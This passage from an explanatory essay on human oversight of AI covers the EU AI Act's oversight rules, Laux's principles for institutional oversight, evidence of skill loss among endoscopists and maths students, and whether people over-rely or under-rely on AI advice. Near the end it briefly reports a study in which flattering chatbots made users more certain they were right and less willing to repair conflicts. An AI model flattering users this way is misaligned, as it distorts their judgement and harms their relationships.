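This is close to a legal description of vigilance. The Act makes vigilance possible but doesn't ensure it. Knowing about automation bias may not prevent it: wrong advice lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan even though they had been trained to evaluate AI. In-Mind calls the Act's approach "at best, empirically naïve". Laux, writing about the draft, objected that it demanded effective oversight but gave little guidance on achieving it.

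The European Parliament proposed in 2023 that people should not interfere with an AI system if doing so would increase the risks or make the system perform worse. The final AI Act left this out. The proposal would have recognized that overriding an AI can be a mistake, but an overseer who cannot tell right advice from wrong would not know when it applied.

The Act came into force in August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. Most of its high-risk rules, including Article 14, were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months for uses such as hiring.

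#### Who oversees the overseers?

Laux divides overseers into two kinds. First-degree overseers can change a decision while it is being made, as the radiologist can when she reads the software's label. Second-degree overseers review decisions afterward, like an auditor who examines a sample of last month's reports. Laux warns that both kinds may lack the necessary skills or have bad incentives.

Adding an auditor is therefore not enough to solve the problem. Laux borrows from democratic theory the idea that citizens can trust a government more safely when its institutions are built on distrust of officials. He proposes six principles for AI oversight: overseers should justify their decisions, serve limited terms and decide collectively, and their institutions should have limited powers, answer to the courts and be transparent.

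These are sensible precautions, but Green and Laux have better evidence that individual oversight fails than that institutional oversight would succeed. Institutions can also be slow. An audit in March may reveal that the software missed tumors in January, too late for some of the patients. And auditors need to know the right answers, which often come from a doctor who noticed that something was wrong.

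For these reasons, few critics want to remove users from oversight altogether. In-Mind treats human oversight as one layer in a larger system of risk management, and recommends defining the overseer's exact task. For example, a radiologist might be asked to flag scans where the software's label contradicts the patient's history. That is much easier than finding every error, and auditors would know from her reports where to look.

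### If the ability to check fades

Deferring to an AI could produce the best results now, but someone who always defers may lose the skill she needs to notice its mistakes. According to Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, one known problem with supervising machines is that operators gradually lose the ability to do the work by hand.

This loss of skill could reinforce itself. The user in the earlier example, who overrides 50% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice, improves on any AI that is right less than 83% of the time. If her skill fades and she overrides only 20% of wrong advice, but still 10% of right advice, that limit falls to 67%. She then has more reason to follow the AI, which gives her even less practice.

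#### Endoscopists in Poland

In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published some of the first evidence from medicine, a study of colonoscopies at four Polish centers that had introduced AI at the end of 2021. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. Once they had the AI, doctors used it for some patients but not others.

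The researchers looked only at patients whom doctors examined without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The true drop could plausibly be between about 2 and 10 percentage points. The doctors were experienced, so they were not simply failing to learn.

The study cannot show that using AI caused the drop, because it compared two periods, and the patients, the workload or something else about the centers could have changed between them. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors might have kept their skill but searched less carefully without the AI's marks. If so, they might need only a reminder to search carefully, rather than practice to restore a lost skill.

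#### Mathematics students in the United States

Students may never acquire a skill if AI does the work for them. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* looked for signs of this in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which students could easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that required them to work with a graph on the screen.

After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, students spent less and less time on word problems relative to graph problems. By 2025, the reduction had reached 27% for college students, 31% for high-school students and 9% for middle-school students, while fifth graders showed no clear change. In a related college placement test, students also became faster on word problems when nobody supervised them, but not when somebody did. This pattern is hard to explain unless students were using AI.

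To measure learning, the researchers used 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised placement tests. The odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students had previously got 70% of such questions right, that share would fall to about 64%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, presumably because students were using AI to answer.

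The evidence on learning is weaker than the evidence on study time. The true fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. The researchers never observed anyone using AI, and the students who took the placement tests were a different group from those whose study time they measured. Four of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, the company that owns ALEKS.

In a randomized experiment with about 1,000 high-school students, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of them unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practiced mathematics. Those students did 48% better in practice than students without it, but 17% worse on an exam taken without AI. By contrast, Irlenbusch cites a 2025 study by Fischer and colleagues in which access to an AI tutor raised students' test scores by 0.23 standard deviations without reducing the effort they put into reading.

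#### What would preserve the skill?

The skill argument supports practice rather than skepticism. A radiologist who reads each scan fully keeps practicing, even if she is not skeptical and always accepts the software's label afterward. She gets no practice if she distrusts the software and rejects its labels without reading the scans.

A hospital could therefore let its radiologists follow an accurate AI in daily work and have them regularly read old scans without it. This would take time but put no patient at risk, and it would show whether their skills were fading. Not every skill needs this kind of practice. Few people regret that accountants no longer add long columns of figures by hand, because calculators are reliable and mistakes are easy to catch in other ways. The case for practice is strongest where AI can fail without warning and a person would then have to take over.

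### Has aversion proved the bigger problem?

Zerilli and colleagues predicted in 2022 that curbing aversion would matter more in the longer term than curbing appreciation. There is good reason to expect this, because aversion does more harm as AI improves, and people who like an algorithm at first may turn against it once they see it make mistakes.

The meta-analyses of human-AI teams support the prediction more than they first seem to. Following wrong advice can only bring a user's accuracy down to the AI's level. To end up less accurate than the AI, the user must reject right advice more often than she successfully corrects wrong advice. So when a team falls short of an AI that is more accurate than its human member, the main cause must be too little reliance, at least on tasks with right and wrong answers. The same is true of the recruiters and of the evaluators in Ghana. According to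 its title, a 2024 medical imaging study by Gaube and colleagues, which In-Mind cites, similarly found that under-reliance harms human-AI collaboration more than over-reliance.

Rejecting correct AI advice is not always aversion in the strict sense, since people may be just as stubborn with human advisers. Even a much more accurate AI might not solve the problem, because a few strange errors could still put people off. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) found that users rejected a high-performing AI because its mistakes seemed unreasonable by human standards. If a chatbot solves a hard equation and then miscounts the letters in a word, people may conclude that it is stupid, though miscounting letters is weak evidence about its ability to solve equations.

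However, aversion has declined over the years without any organized effort to reduce it, and may continue to. Harvard's D3 research institute describes a study of Americans' attitudes to AI in different jobs. Respondents supported automating 30% of occupations, which rose to 58% when AI clearly outperformed people. They objected on principle to automating a small group of occupations, and better performance did not change their minds. If aversion based on poor performance fades as AI improves, there will be less aversion to curb.

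Chatbots have also made excessive reliance a larger concern than it was in 2022. People in Shaw and Nave's experiments followed most of the wrong answers they received, and those in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments stopped admitting that they did not know. Irlenbusch describes a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in which flattering chatbots made users more certain that they were right and less willing to repair personal conflicts. Nobody can calculate the accuracy of advice about a quarrel, so the argument that AI is becoming more accurate is little reassurance in such cases. Bhatt and Weller, two of the 2022 review's three authors, later worked on Inuwa-Dutse and colleagues' study of algorithmic loafing, which warns that loafing could critically degrade performance in high-stakes work.

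Whether over-reliance or under-reliance is worse depends on how much harm each does. If an AI is right 99% of the time, a user who rejects a tenth of its right advice makes about ten avoidable mistakes per 100 answers, while a user who accepts everything makes one. Over-reliance would be the bigger problem only if following wrong advice did at least ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice. That is plausible for a missed tumor, but not for most everyday questions.

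So far, the prediction has held up well for tools that give advice on questions with known answers, and less well for chatbots. Four years is also a short time to test a claim about the longer term. A better test would follow the same users for several years as their AI improved, and record how much correct advice they rejected, how much incorrect advice they followed, and the consequences of each mistake.
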